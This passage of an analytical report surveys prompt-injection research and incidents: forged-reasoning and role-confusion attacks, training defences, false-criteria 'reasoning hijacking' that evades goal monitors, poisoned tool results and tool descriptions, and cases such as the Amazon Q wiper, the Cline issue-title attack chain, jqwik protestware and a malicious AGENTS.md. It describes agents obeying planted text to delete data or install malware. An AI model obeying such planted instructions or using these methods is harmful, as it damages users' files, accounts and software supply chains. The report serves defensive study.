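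The attack also worked on other developers' models, succeeding 92% of the time on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% on MiniMax-M2. It succeeded less often on the GPT-5 models, at 17–52%. Ye and colleagues expect further training to teach models to recognise this particular format.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) is more pessimistic, concluding that the threat from forged-reasoning attacks on agents grows as models improve. In its tests, reworded forgeries succeeded 98–100% of the time on GPT models and 44% of the time on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. But three models, one of them GPT-4o, are too few to establish a trend. The GPT-5 results suggest that the threat shrinks as models improve, although those models also had extra safety training.

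### Whether confusion causes the hijacking

If role confusion explains prompt injection, measuring it should predict which attacks succeed. Ye and colleagues tested this with 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out its secrets file. Each attempt planted the same command inside one of 212 templates. Some templates said explicitly that the text came from the user, some imitated other models' chat formats, and some claimed no role. They measured the Userness of the command only, leaving out the template.

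The attack success rate rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. Templates that claimed to be the user may be better attacks whatever their Userness, so Ye and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression that controlled for the role each template claimed. Userness still had a coefficient of 6.01 (standard error 1.30), so raising it by ten percentage points multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. In a similar test of 626 forged-reasoning attempts in chat, success rose from 9% to 90% with CoTness.

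This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the text themselves and saw both confusion and success change. But a template could make a model more obedient in some other way and raise Userness as a side effect. Ruling that out requires changing the hidden states directly while keeping the text the same.

Russinovich of Microsoft did this in *CounterSteer* (2026). Shifting the hidden states along the direction that separates user text from tool text changed how often attacks succeeded on gpt-oss-20b, but not on Qwen3-30B, where the Userness of the planted text also didn't predict success. A different direction worked on both models. Russinovich found it by comparing cases where a model followed a planted instruction with cases where it resisted. Subtracting such a direction from all tool results cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9% across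 five models. So something inside these models controls whether they follow planted text, but it isn't always their representation of the user role.

All 1,000 attempts by Ye and colleagues, and the 626 in chat, were on gpt-oss-20b, the model on which Russinovich confirms the link. Ye and colleagues probed four models for style, including Qwen3-30B, but they didn't test whether confusion predicted success on Qwen3-30B.

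Yu and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they swapped the component of the hidden state along their role direction between two prompts. In layers 18–22, this changed the model's choice of tool in 82–98% of cases. But both prompts were genuine requests, one for the weather and one for a sum, so there was no difference in role to transfer, and the direction probably also carries information about the requested action. On AgentDojo attacks, moving hidden states along the same role direction left the attack success rate near its starting value of 34.6%, whereas using a direction fitted to hijacked and resisted runs lowered it to 21.2%. The pattern was the same in Llama-3.1-8B.

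A failed intervention of this kind doesn't refute the account, because a direction that predicts role well may not be one the model uses to choose its next action. But the evidence supports some parts of the account better than others. Style strongly affects how at least four models represent the source of text, and removing the reasoning style makes forgeries much less effective on every model in the style test. In gpt-oss-20b, the style probably makes forgeries more effective by confusing the model's representation of the source, but this explanation is doubtful for Qwen3-30B.

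In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), Gupta and Tembey of the security company Operant AI extended the work to two more recent open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. They ran 2,000 attacks on each model and compared them with 1,000 harmless inputs. A score adapted from the role probes separated successful attacks from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for unsuccessful attacks. This fits the idea that role confusion accompanies successful attacks, but they measured Systemness, not Userness, and Systemness in gpt-oss-20b depended heavily on position. A score based on how far the model's attention shifted away from the user's task did better, at 0.95 and 0.89 for successful attacks.

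None of these studies probes the leading closed models of late 2026. A probe needs a model's hidden states, which the developers of closed models don't share. Outsiders can still test whether forged reasoning works on such a model, but they can't test whether the model represents the forgery as its own thought.

Outside text can also get into a model's reasoning without any imitation. Russinovich studied attacks in which the agent calls the right tool but with an argument the attacker chose. Probes on the planted text and the rest of the prompt after it predicted whether an attack would succeed about as well as chance (AUROC 0.45–0.53). Probes taken while the model was writing the altered argument reached 0.82–0.90. In between, the model had quoted the planted sentence in its chain of thought and then adopted it, so the sentence was now in text correctly labelled as the model's own.

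### Training models to resist

Developers have mostly responded by training models on examples of attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) sets out the main methods in a common notation. Let aₜ be the action a model takes at step t when its context is clean, and let H′ₜ be that context with an attack planted in it.

- StruQ trains the model to take the clean action anyway, by minimising −Σₜ log π(aₜ | H′ₜ), where π is the probability the model gives to an action.
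- SecAlign uses pairs of responses to a contaminated prompt, and trains the model to prefer the one that serves the user over the one that follows the planted text.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model act and then scores the result. The reward is u(1 − v), where u is 1 if the model finished the user's task and v is 1 if it carried out the attacker's. The model earns it only by doing the first without the second.

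These methods can work very well against attacks that don't adapt. Russinovich trained gpt-oss-20b with SecAlign and tested it on two sets of fixed attacks, which had succeeded 70% and 65% of the time on the original model. None of the 161 attempts succeeded on the trained model. On AgentDojo, an attacker that kept rewriting its text succeeded 16% of the time against the trained model and 67% against the original.

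The gap between fixed attacks and trained ones can be much wider. *PISmith* (2026) reports that OpenAI equipped GPT-5 with defences against prompt injection. In the paper's agent tests, every fixed attack failed on GPT-5-nano, but an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning reached a success rate of 95%.

Ye and colleagues take gaps like this as evidence that models have memorised known attacks and don't perceive roles. They add that memorising has drawbacks even when it works. A model that has learned to treat uploads as suspicious will hesitate over uploads the user wants, and one that has learned to treat text resembling reasoning as suspicious has to treat some of its own reasoning the same way.

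Their argument about costs is convincing, but perceiving the source of text and memorising attacks don't seem to be the only possibilities. A model that only partly recognises where text came from would also sometimes fail against a persistent attacker. And a model could resist by checking whether an action serves the user's task, which doesn't require it to identify the source correctly or to have seen the attack before.

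### The November 2026 finding

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reports on an experiment from the *PIPETTE* paper by He and colleagues. In three of four tests, agents trained on the larger of two collections of attacks were easier to hijack than agents trained on the smaller one. The experiment did not compare trained agents with untrained ones, so it doesn't show that training on attacks makes an agent easier to hijack.

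The collections came from two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which He and colleagues ran against two small models on 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith hijacked 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer hijacked 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained each model on each collection in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitation of clean actions, as in StruQ. They then tested the trained models on 40 new tasks with three kinds of attack absent from the training. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked under whichever attack worked best.

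| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

Only the first row shows a difference of more than two tasks. The Llama rows are also a weak test of size, because the two collections for that model were nearly equal, at 1,671 and 1,783 attacks. So the evidence that a bigger collection can produce a weaker defence comes mainly from one comparison. Zorz adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Even the version hijacked on 19 of them was therefore probably safer than it would have been without the training.

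He and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. An attack tool is rewarded for every success, so once it finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it tends to repeat that trick in new words. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers reported that it satisfied them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To test their explanation, He and colleagues sorted the attacks by underlying strategy and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies in each tool's collection accounted for a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early rounds, even as its collection grew. Training on thousands of attacks may therefore have taught the model to resist only a handful of tricks, the weakness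 that Ye and colleagues expect from memorising.

The models trained by imitation look safest in the table, but they also became worse at ordinary work. Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of clean tasks before training and 49.5% or 53.6% after imitation, depending on the collection. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 40.2% to about 16%. Some of the apparent safety may come from agents doing less, since an agent that gives up whenever it meets text that resembles an instruction is hard to hijack.

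He and colleagues built their own system, which rewards the attack tool for finding new strategies and trains the agent to reason about whether each action serves the user's request. Across three models, attackers that could rewrite their text about 250 times per task succeeded on 0–10% of the same 40 tasks. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of clean tasks, slightly more than before training. These results are good, but they come from small models and a small set of tasks.

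Some planted text would work even on a model that perceived every role correctly. In the banking tasks of Russinovich's tests on gpt-oss-20b, the attacker's most successful text was a false line item on a bill, in a task that relied on the document for the payment details. It contained no command and didn't imitate the user or the model's reasoning. The agent used it as information, which is how a model is supposed to treat tool output under the instruction hierarchy. False criteria for a decision can work the same way.

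## How the plan changes while the stated goal stays the same

The false line item in Russinovich's banking tests changed a payment without giving the agent any command. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, study a similar weakness in the decisions models make. In reasoning hijacking, unlike goal hijacking, the attacker leaves the user's task alone and supplies false criteria or reasoning that alter the decision. The researchers set three conditions:

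1. The task instruction stays the same.
2. No planted text commands a particular answer or a different task.
3. The decision differs from the one the model makes without the planted text.

The main example is a spam filter. In a clean run, the model recognises a scam email with no links as spam. The attacker adds a sentence, worded as an update, under which only emails with active links now count as spam. The model looks for links, finds none and lets the scam through. Every step after the false rule is correct, so the model's reasoning would look normal to anyone reading it. In a goal hijack on the same email, the attacker would have told the model to ignore its task and answer "not spam", which is much easier to notice.

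### Why a model adopts a false rule

When a model has to make a judgement, it often writes down criteria, checks the input against them and then answers. Users rarely supply these criteria. For example, the question "Is this email spam?" doesn't define spam. An attacker can therefore plant a false rule about what counts as spam without contradicting the user, whereas a goal hijack has to override the user's instruction.

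The rule can also be nearly right. A rule that spam must contain links sounds reasonable because plenty of spam does, but some spam has none. Liu and colleagues point out that even a clear example of a category usually fails some of the rules of thumb for it. Treating one of those rules as a strict requirement produces the wrong answer.

In the full attack, the rule comes with text that checks the email against it and concludes that the email fails. As with forged reasoning, the model may continue from this argument instead of making its own.

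### The criteria experiment

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on three tasks: detecting spam, toxic comments and negative film reviews. They used 1,000 emails, 1,000 comments and 2,000 reviews, half from each category, and five open models with about 4 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). One model wrote the planted text and another made the decisions. They counted only the inputs that the second model classified correctly without an attack:

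attack success rate = correct decisions that the attack flips ÷ all decisions that were correct without it

Each task has only two possible answers, so a model that guessed at random under attack would score 50%.

They also tried three defences that a developer can add to the prompt: a warning about malicious users, a short reminder not to follow commands in the email, and a repeat of the task after the email. The table gives the success rates on spam with Qwen3-4B, the smallest model.

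| Attack | No defence | Warning | Reminder | Task repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combined attack (goal hijacking) | 100% | 64.2% | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Topic Attack (goal hijacking) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Criteria attack (reasoning hijacking) | 92.7% | 86.9% | 92.4% | 94.2% |

The warning cut the combined attack's success rate by more than a third and hardly affected the criteria attack. Liu and colleagues conclude that defences against changed instructions work less well when the attacker changes the criteria instead. But Topic Attack, a goal hijack that leads the model by stages to a new instruction, succeeded 100% of the time on all three tasks, whatever the defence. So an attacker could get past the defences on this model without preserving the goal. The results for Gemma-3-27B support their claim better. The criteria attack succeeded at least 93.7% of the time on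 every task and with every defence, whereas Topic Attack's success rate fell to 45.6% on reviews when the prompt included the warning.

The results against StruQ and SecAlign, which train models to ignore planted commands, are also mixed.

| Task | Defence | Criteria attack | Best goal-hijacking attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments | StruQ | 47.3% | 18.1% |
| Toxic comments | SecAlign | 15.2% | 15.4% |
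| Negative reviews | StruQ | 56.1% | 11.0% |
| Negative reviews | SecAlign | 22.8% | 3.7% |
| Spam | StruQ | 58.9% | 39.6% |
| Spam | SecAlign | 55.3% | 84.8% |

Liu and colleagues describe a blind spot in both defences. The StruQ results support this, since the criteria attack did best on every task. Against SecAlign, the attack was clearly ahead only on reviews, where it still failed more than three quarters of the time. Training a model to ignore planted commands seems to help it resist planted criteria too, at least on some tasks.

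The main attack also fits the second condition poorly, because its worked check ends by stating the wrong answer, which comes close to commanding it. A version with the false rules but no worked check tests the idea more cleanly. On Qwen3-4B, it flipped 59.2% of spam decisions, 61.6% of comment decisions and 35.3% of review decisions, compared with 92.7%, 89.9% and 78.2% for the full attack. These lower rates are not far from random guessing. But several of the weaker goal hijacks flipped under 10% of decisions on every task, so odd text at the end of an email doesn't by itself make this model guess. False rules alone are often enough to flip a decision, although the worked check accounts for much of the full attack's success.

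The attacker doesn't need examples of the victim's own email. Rules drawn from 1,000 artificial emails flipped 97.9% of Gemma-3-27B's correct decisions on the real ones. Across the five models and three tasks, higher accuracy on ordinary inputs went with higher vulnerability (r = 0.62). Liu and colleagues suggest that models do well on easy tasks by relying on shortcuts, which an attacker can replace with others. With so few models and tasks, that explanation is tentative.

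### False facts

These results all come from classification tasks, and Liu and colleagues caution that they may not transfer to agents working through many steps. An agent that sorts mail makes the same kind of decision as one of its steps, so a false rule would probably affect that step. We can only infer how far the error would carry into later steps. Researchers have measured some related changes in tool-using agents, including the effects of false facts.

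*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) compares two notices an agent might find while booking a flight. One is an instruction to ignore the site's competitors. The other is a promise to refund 90% of the fare after three days. The promise is an attack only if it is false, and an agent can't tell from the wording whether it is. Schlichtkrull therefore argues that defences which look for planted instructions are ineffective against this kind of attack.

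Schlichtkrull wrote 60 scenarios in which a research agent had found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. The 19 models tested passed it on in 62–98% of cases. Adding a fact-check and a warning about the source reduced this to 0–32%. Schlichtkrull gave the models both, whereas a working agent would have to recognise that it needed them and find them itself.

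In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let agents call the tools themselves. They gave 14 models a web search tool, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that did arithmetic. They then replaced the relevant part of each tool's result with a plausible falsehood.

| Tool | Agent used the falsehood | Agent used it when it could answer correctly without the tool |
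| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summarising model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Arithmetic program | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The second column matters more, because an agent that doesn't know the answer has good reason to rely on its tools. More capable models did better but still failed often. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 gave the falsehood in place of a correct answer 33–40% of the time.

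Sometimes the agent reported a wrong answer even though the right one was in its context. In the arithmetic runs where two Qwen models gave the false number, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning 88–96% of the time and stated the correct number 64–73% of the time. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that used a false search or arithmetic result included a warning to the user.

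Agents did worse on tasks that combined tools. When they had to look up a fact and then calculate with it, and both results were false, accuracy fell from about 98% to 20–26%. So a false result in one step can make the next step wrong, at least in two-step tasks.

Yang and colleagues studied unreliable tools, not attackers, and altered the relevant content wherever the tool returned it. An attacker on the open web would usually control only some of the sources. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied that share by having agents judge factual claims using ten retrieved passages, some of them false. With no false passages, 8% of verdicts were wrong. One false passage raised this to 40%, three to 56% and five to 58%, so most of the increase came from the first. These figures leave out cases in which the agent declined to give a verdict. Passages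 written in the neutral style of a news agency misled agents more often than academic or gossipy ones. The five models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old by late 2026, so the error rates may not hold for current models. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that write long research reports, where limited exposure to misleading documents could lead to a false conclusion in the final report.

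In principle, a false fact can change an agent's action as easily as its answer. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete unused databases, and a planted note describes a live database as retired. If the note were true, deleting that database would be a reasonable way to carry out the task. These experiments make such a case plausible, but they measured answers and verdicts, not deletions.

### Tool choice

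An attacker who publishes a tool can word its description so that an agent picks it over other tools that do the same job. The user's goal and the kind of tool the agent calls stay the same, but the attacker's program now receives the data and carries out the action. The agent sees only the message the program returns, so it generally can't tell what else the program did.

In *MCPXKIT* (2025), a tool that described itself as the best option succeeded more than 70% of the time, though each test had only ten runs. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) studied descriptions that resemble those of ordinary tools and contain no obvious commands. Agents chose the attacker's tool 83% of the time on average, and 92% of the time on GPT-5, which the researchers hadn't used to prepare the descriptions. Chance probably accounts for part of this, since an agent with two equivalent tools has to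 pick one.

Participants in a user study couldn't tell these tool descriptions from genuine ones, and automated detectors flagged at most 4.25% of them. The same detectors caught up to 100% of the descriptions from some earlier attacks, which contained explicit instructions to choose the tool. The experiment measured only which tool the agent selected, not any resulting harm, which would depend on what the attacker's program did next.

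### Shifting priorities and gradual drift

An attacker can also change how much weight an agent gives to different considerations. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks that unfold over many steps, gives the example of a user who asks a shopping agent to put low prices first. As the agent browses, product descriptions and search results keep promoting something other than low prices, such as a particular brand. Each piece of text looks harmless, but together they can change what the agent buys.

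Jiang and colleagues call this objective drifting. Whether it counts as goal hijacking depends on how the goal is described. The goal has changed if it was to buy the cheapest suitable product, but not if it was just to buy the product. A monitor given only the broader description would have no grounds to flag the agent's behaviour.

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with and without two simple defences. One repeats the user's request at every step, and the other is a small classifier that checks tool results for malicious instructions.

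| Model | No defence | Request repeated | Instruction detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 | 92.2% | 69.0% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 51.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% | 31.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1 | 67.4% | 37.9% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 10.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3% | 0% | 5.3% |

Vulnerability to this kind of drift varied greatly between models, so high vulnerability isn't inevitable. The detector's success on four of the models suggests that much of the planted text looked like instructions. Some of it was worded as overriding the user's preferences or redefining the task, so the results don't show how well an attacker could shift an agent's priorities using only facts.

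Spreading an attack over several steps seems to help the attacker, but the evidence comes from a different attack in the same benchmark, in which the attacker adds a second task to the user's. On GPT-5.1, a single planted message succeeded 2.1% of the time, and a version spread over several steps succeeded 21.5% of the time. Neither version succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The single message was fixed, while the longer attack adapted to the agent's responses, so the gap may be due as much to adaptation as to the use of several steps. *ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 78–97% on long tasks across seven undefended models, but the attacker was the agent's own user, so the figures don't measure steering by an outsider.

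Agents can also drift because of what is already in their context. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), all the agents drifted further from their assigned goal when they had spent longer on an intermediate one, and stating the assigned goal more firmly reduced the drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that most newer models resist ordinary adversarial pressure, but often continue a weaker agent's drift when they take over its context. This effect appeared in a simulated stock-trading task, and a hospital triage task suggested that it depends heavily on the setting. If it holds more widely, an attacker might steer a strong agent by first steering a weaker one that hands work to it, but that is an inference from these results.

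### Why checks for a changed goal can miss a changed decision

Many defences look for signs that an agent has left the user's task. To test whether reasoning hijacking produces such signs, Liu and colleagues added small requirements to the spam task, such as answering in a set format, and measured how often Gemma-3-27B still met them under attack. Under the criteria attack, it met three of the four requirements 98% of the time, compared with at most 49% under any goal hijack. It met the fourth 76% of the time, slightly more often than with no attack. A monitor looking for an abandoned task would have had little to detect, because the model followed its instructions closely and its wrong answer was one of the two the user had allowed.

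The comparison is somewhat unfair to goal hijacking, because those attacks used instructions to output a bare label, which almost guaranteed that the output would break the format. A goal hijack written to follow the format might also have passed. The result for the criteria attack doesn't depend on this comparison.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, turn the missing protection into a formal condition, which they call judgment integrity. As before, let I be the user's instruction, C the outside content and d the planted text, and let J be the agent's decision. The condition is

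J(I, C + d) = J(I, C)

for every d that doesn't change the correct answer. Their example is an agent reviewing a scientific paper in which someone has inserted a sentence about how highly experts regard it. The sentence has no bearing on the quality of the work, so the score should stay the same.

Qu and colleagues find that several well-known defences don't enforce this condition. TaskShield checks whether each tool call serves the user's task, Progent allows only the calls that a policy permits, and CaMeL fixes the sequence of calls from the user's request alone. In the review example, the user wants the agent to submit a score, so all three would allow a call that submits an inflated score. These defences can still limit the consequences of a bad decision.

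Other kinds of monitoring may do better. Liu and colleagues measured how much of the model's attention stayed on the original instruction. The criteria attack reduced this attention less than goal hijacking did, but enough to separate attacked inputs from clean ones. The measurement requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it only on the three classification tasks.

Judgment integrity is also hard to check, because somebody has to know which planted text leaves the correct answer unchanged. That is easy for the praise in the scientific paper but much harder for Schlichtkrull's refund offer, which should change the agent's decision if it is genuine. An agent that ignored every such offer would be safer, but it would miss real discounts that the user wanted it to find. The agent or its monitor therefore has to check whether the offer is genuine, and comparing the purchase with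 the user's request doesn't show that.

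## Destructive operations set off by an attacker

A steered agent can do damage without breaking into anything. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI agent closes ticket, drops a production table* summarises a 2026 demonstration by Eve Security. The agent's job was to close a ticket in Linear, a tool for tracking a team's work. It closed the ticket but also deleted a table from a live database.

An attack like this uses the agent's own account, which can already delete tables, so the attacker needs no stolen password or database bug. The agent sends a valid command, and the database checks only the account's permission, as the operating system did at Tymshare.

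To cause lasting damage this way, an attacker needs five things to happen:

1. The planted text gets into the agent's context.
2. The model acts on it.
3. The agent's credentials allow the destructive act.
4. Nothing blocks the tool call before it runs.
5. The victim has no copy to restore from.

Many agent programs ask the user before running a command, which should help to block an attacker's commands, but they often exempt commands that look harmless. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* describes how planted text could make Amazon's coding assistant run any command on a developer's machine without consent. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledged that commands such as "find" could run without confirmation once a user with an open chat session had accessed a malicious file. "Find" searches for files, but it can also delete them or start another program.

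The evidence for these attacks comes in three grades. Confirmed damage means an attack made an unwanted change to a real system. A live attempt is an attack on real users that caused no known damage. In a demonstration, researchers carry out the attack themselves.

### Amazon Q, July 2025

In July 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, released a coding extension containing an instruction to wipe the user's files and cloud account. The extension was Amazon Q Developer for the code editor Visual Studio Code.

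The attacker got in through AWS's build service, CodeBuild, which automatically ran code from pull requests submitted by outsiders. AWS's *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild* (2025) explains that this code could extract CodeBuild's access token for the repository from the build machine's memory. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token had inappropriate permissions. The attacker used it to add code to the extension's repository, and the next release automatically included that code.

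Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* pieced together most of the sequence from public GitHub records. Times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 13 July, 20:10 | The attacker adds the wiping instruction to a backup script |
| 13 July, 20:30 | The attacker changes the packaging script so that production builds include the backup script, but test builds don't |
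| 17 July, 20:29 | AWS releases version 1.84.0 with the planted code |
| 18 July, 23:21 | AWS reverses the change to the packaging script |
| 19 July, 03:58 | AWS releases a clean version, 1.85.0 |
| 23 July, 14:02 | The news site 404 Media publishes the story |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its security bulletin |

Zenity Labs quotes a 404 Media report in which the hacker claimed to have submitted a pull request from a random account in late June and received administrator credentials. Zenity found no activity in June by the account that later planted the code, but the hacker may have used a different account for the pull request.

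The planted code would have started Amazon Q's separate command-line agent with permission to use every tool without asking, and given it the instruction. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) lists the targets as local files and the developer's AWS storage buckets, servers and user accounts. The agent would have deleted the cloud resources through AWS's ordinary command-line tool, presumably with the credentials the developer had stored for that tool.

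Accounts differ on whether the code ran. AWS found that it was "unsuccessful in executing due to a syntax error", whereas Wiz's *CodeBreach* reports that it ran on users' machines but failed because of a typo. Tenable's vulnerability entry, *CVE-2025-8217*, largely reconciles the two accounts. The planted code ran when the extension started, but the error stopped it from calling the command-line agent. No model received the instruction, so the case does not show whether Amazon Q would have obeyed it. AWS reported no changes to customers' systems.

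According to SC Media, the hacker said the wiper was deliberately defective and was meant as a warning, to see whether AWS would publicly admit its poor security. The error is consistent with that claim, but it could also have been an ordinary mistake. OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025) credits safeguards with preventing the damage, whereas AWS attributed this to a broken line of code.

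*Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) reported that the extension had nearly one million installs. The number of people exposed was probably much smaller, because version 1.84.0 was the newest version for only about 31 hours and the attack also needed the command-line agent to be on the same machine. AWS's bulletin doesn't give a count.

The repository's history shows that AWS removed the attacker's change on 18 July, about 27 hours after the release and five days after the attacker planted the code. Three people reviewed the removal, which Zenity found unusual for the project, so AWS had probably recognised the problem by then. AWS credits security researchers with reporting the problem. Toulas dates their report to 23 July and the clean version to 24 July, but the repository's history is better evidence. AWS's own page dates its bulletin to 23 July,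 about 11 hours after 404 Media's story, though AWSInsider gives 19 July. McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, concluded that AWS had failed the hacker's test.

The Amazon Q incident was therefore a real attempt that caused no known damage. Wiz later found a similar weakness in the build settings of other AWS repositories. After checking its logs, AWS (2026) concluded that no other actor had exploited it.

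### Cline, February 2026

In the Cline case, an attacker probably steered an agent. Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, its developers set up a second agent, running on Claude, to sort issues opened on Cline's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands.

Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, showed how an attacker could get from an issue's title to control of Cline's releases:

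1. The attacker opens an issue whose title presents installing a software package as a necessary setup step. The program copies the title into the agent's prompt.
2. The agent installs the package. The package's installation script runs the attacker's code before the agent has a chance to inspect it.
3. The code fills a storage cache with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub discards the legitimate files to make room, and the code puts altered files in their place.
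4. Cline's nightly release job loads the altered files, which steal the tokens for publishing new versions.
5. The attacker publishes a version of Cline.

Khan tested the first part on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package every time. The title also included an instruction to continue sorting the issue afterwards, so an agent steered this way could finish its normal job, and a maintainer reading its reply might notice nothing.

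Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that the sorting agent could only read the repository and write to issues, so it couldn't have published a release itself. But it shared a cache with the release job, so the attacker could use ordinary hacking techniques to get from the agent to the release job. Limiting an agent's credentials is therefore not enough if its commands can alter something that a program with more access relies on.

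Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, tried to reach Cline several more times without getting a proper response, and published it on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the vulnerable workflows and began replacing its tokens. It deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. The page Cline used to check its work showed no active tokens.

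On 10 February, someone wrote anonymously to Khan claiming to have credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything. On 17 February, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

That version also installed OpenClaw, the personal agent, on the user's machine. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates the severity as low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the rest of the package matched the previous release. The Hacker News (2026) reported about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew the version. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

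The security company StepSecurity detected the suspicious release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after its publication, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Tracing the release back to the agent took much longer. *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise* describes how an investigator used an AI forensics tool on 18 February to identify an issue opened about three weeks earlier, on 28 January, with a title matching Khan's test. The attacker had apparently found the test in public before Khan published the flaw.

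Khan had also noticed suspicious failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February, which fits that date. At the time, Khan was unsure whether the attacker had got in through the sorting agent. The issue makes this very likely, although the public evidence is mainly the matching title, the timing and the later use of a stolen token.

The Cline attack caused confirmed damage, because people received software they hadn't asked for, but the damage was mild because the release destroyed nothing. The same token would have let the attacker publish a version that deleted users' files. Until Cline replaced its other tokens, an attacker who had them could have done the same to its editor extension, for which Cline had recently announced five million installs. Cline checked the releases from that period and found no unauthorised ones.

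### Planted instructions in a library and a Downloads folder

Johannes Link maintains jqwik, a free library for testing Java programs. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) recounts that Link opposes the use of coding agents and, on 25 May 2026, released version 1.10.0 with a deliberately planted instruction for agents to delete a project's jqwik tests and code. Link didn't need to break into projects that used jqwik, because their developers already trusted its releases.

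The library printed the instruction whenever the tests ran, then used control codes to erase it from the developer's terminal, much like the trick Trail of Bits described for tool descriptions. The instruction stayed in the raw output that a coding agent usually receives. *protestware for coding agents* (2026) notes that the text also stays readable in build logs and code editors' test panels.

A user spotted the line in a build log two days after the release, checked the library's compiled code and reported it publicly. In the one documented encounter with an agent, Claude Code flagged the instruction on the first test run, refused to follow it and traced it to the library. Snyk knew of no damage. Link then released version 1.10.1, which replaced the instruction to delete with a request that agents not use the library. The new message was visible unless the user chose to hide it.

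An agent that obeyed would have used the developer's permission to change the project's files. Version control could have restored work the developer had already saved to it, but not newer changes. Claude Code's refusal is encouraging, but the instruction was a blunt command of a familiar kind, so we can't infer much about how the same agent would handle a deletion presented as part of the user's task.

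*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a live attempt to install malware, which the company Forever Security reported on 22 October 2026. A customer's Downloads folder contained a file named AGENTS.md, a configuration file like CLAUDE.md. The file contained instructions for the agent to install a package already known to be malicious. To install it, the agent would have needed only the ability to run commands on the customer's machine.

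Forever reported that it stopped the agent before any code ran, but it couldn't establish how the file had got there, and nobody knows how long it was there. In Forever's own tests, similar files hijacked both OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. By Forever's account, the customer's agent didn't run the malware, though the title of Fadilpašić (2026), *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, could suggest that it did.

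### Demonstrations

Researchers can carry attacks further because they choose the agent's permissions and test on systems where damage doesn't matter. In December 2025, the security company Straiker showed that an email could make Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, delete files from a user's Google Drive. The user had given the agent access to both Gmail and Drive, and asked it to handle any organising tasks in the inbox. The email presented the deletions as one of those tasks. Google Drive keeps deleted files in its trash for 30 days, so a user who noticed in time could recover them.

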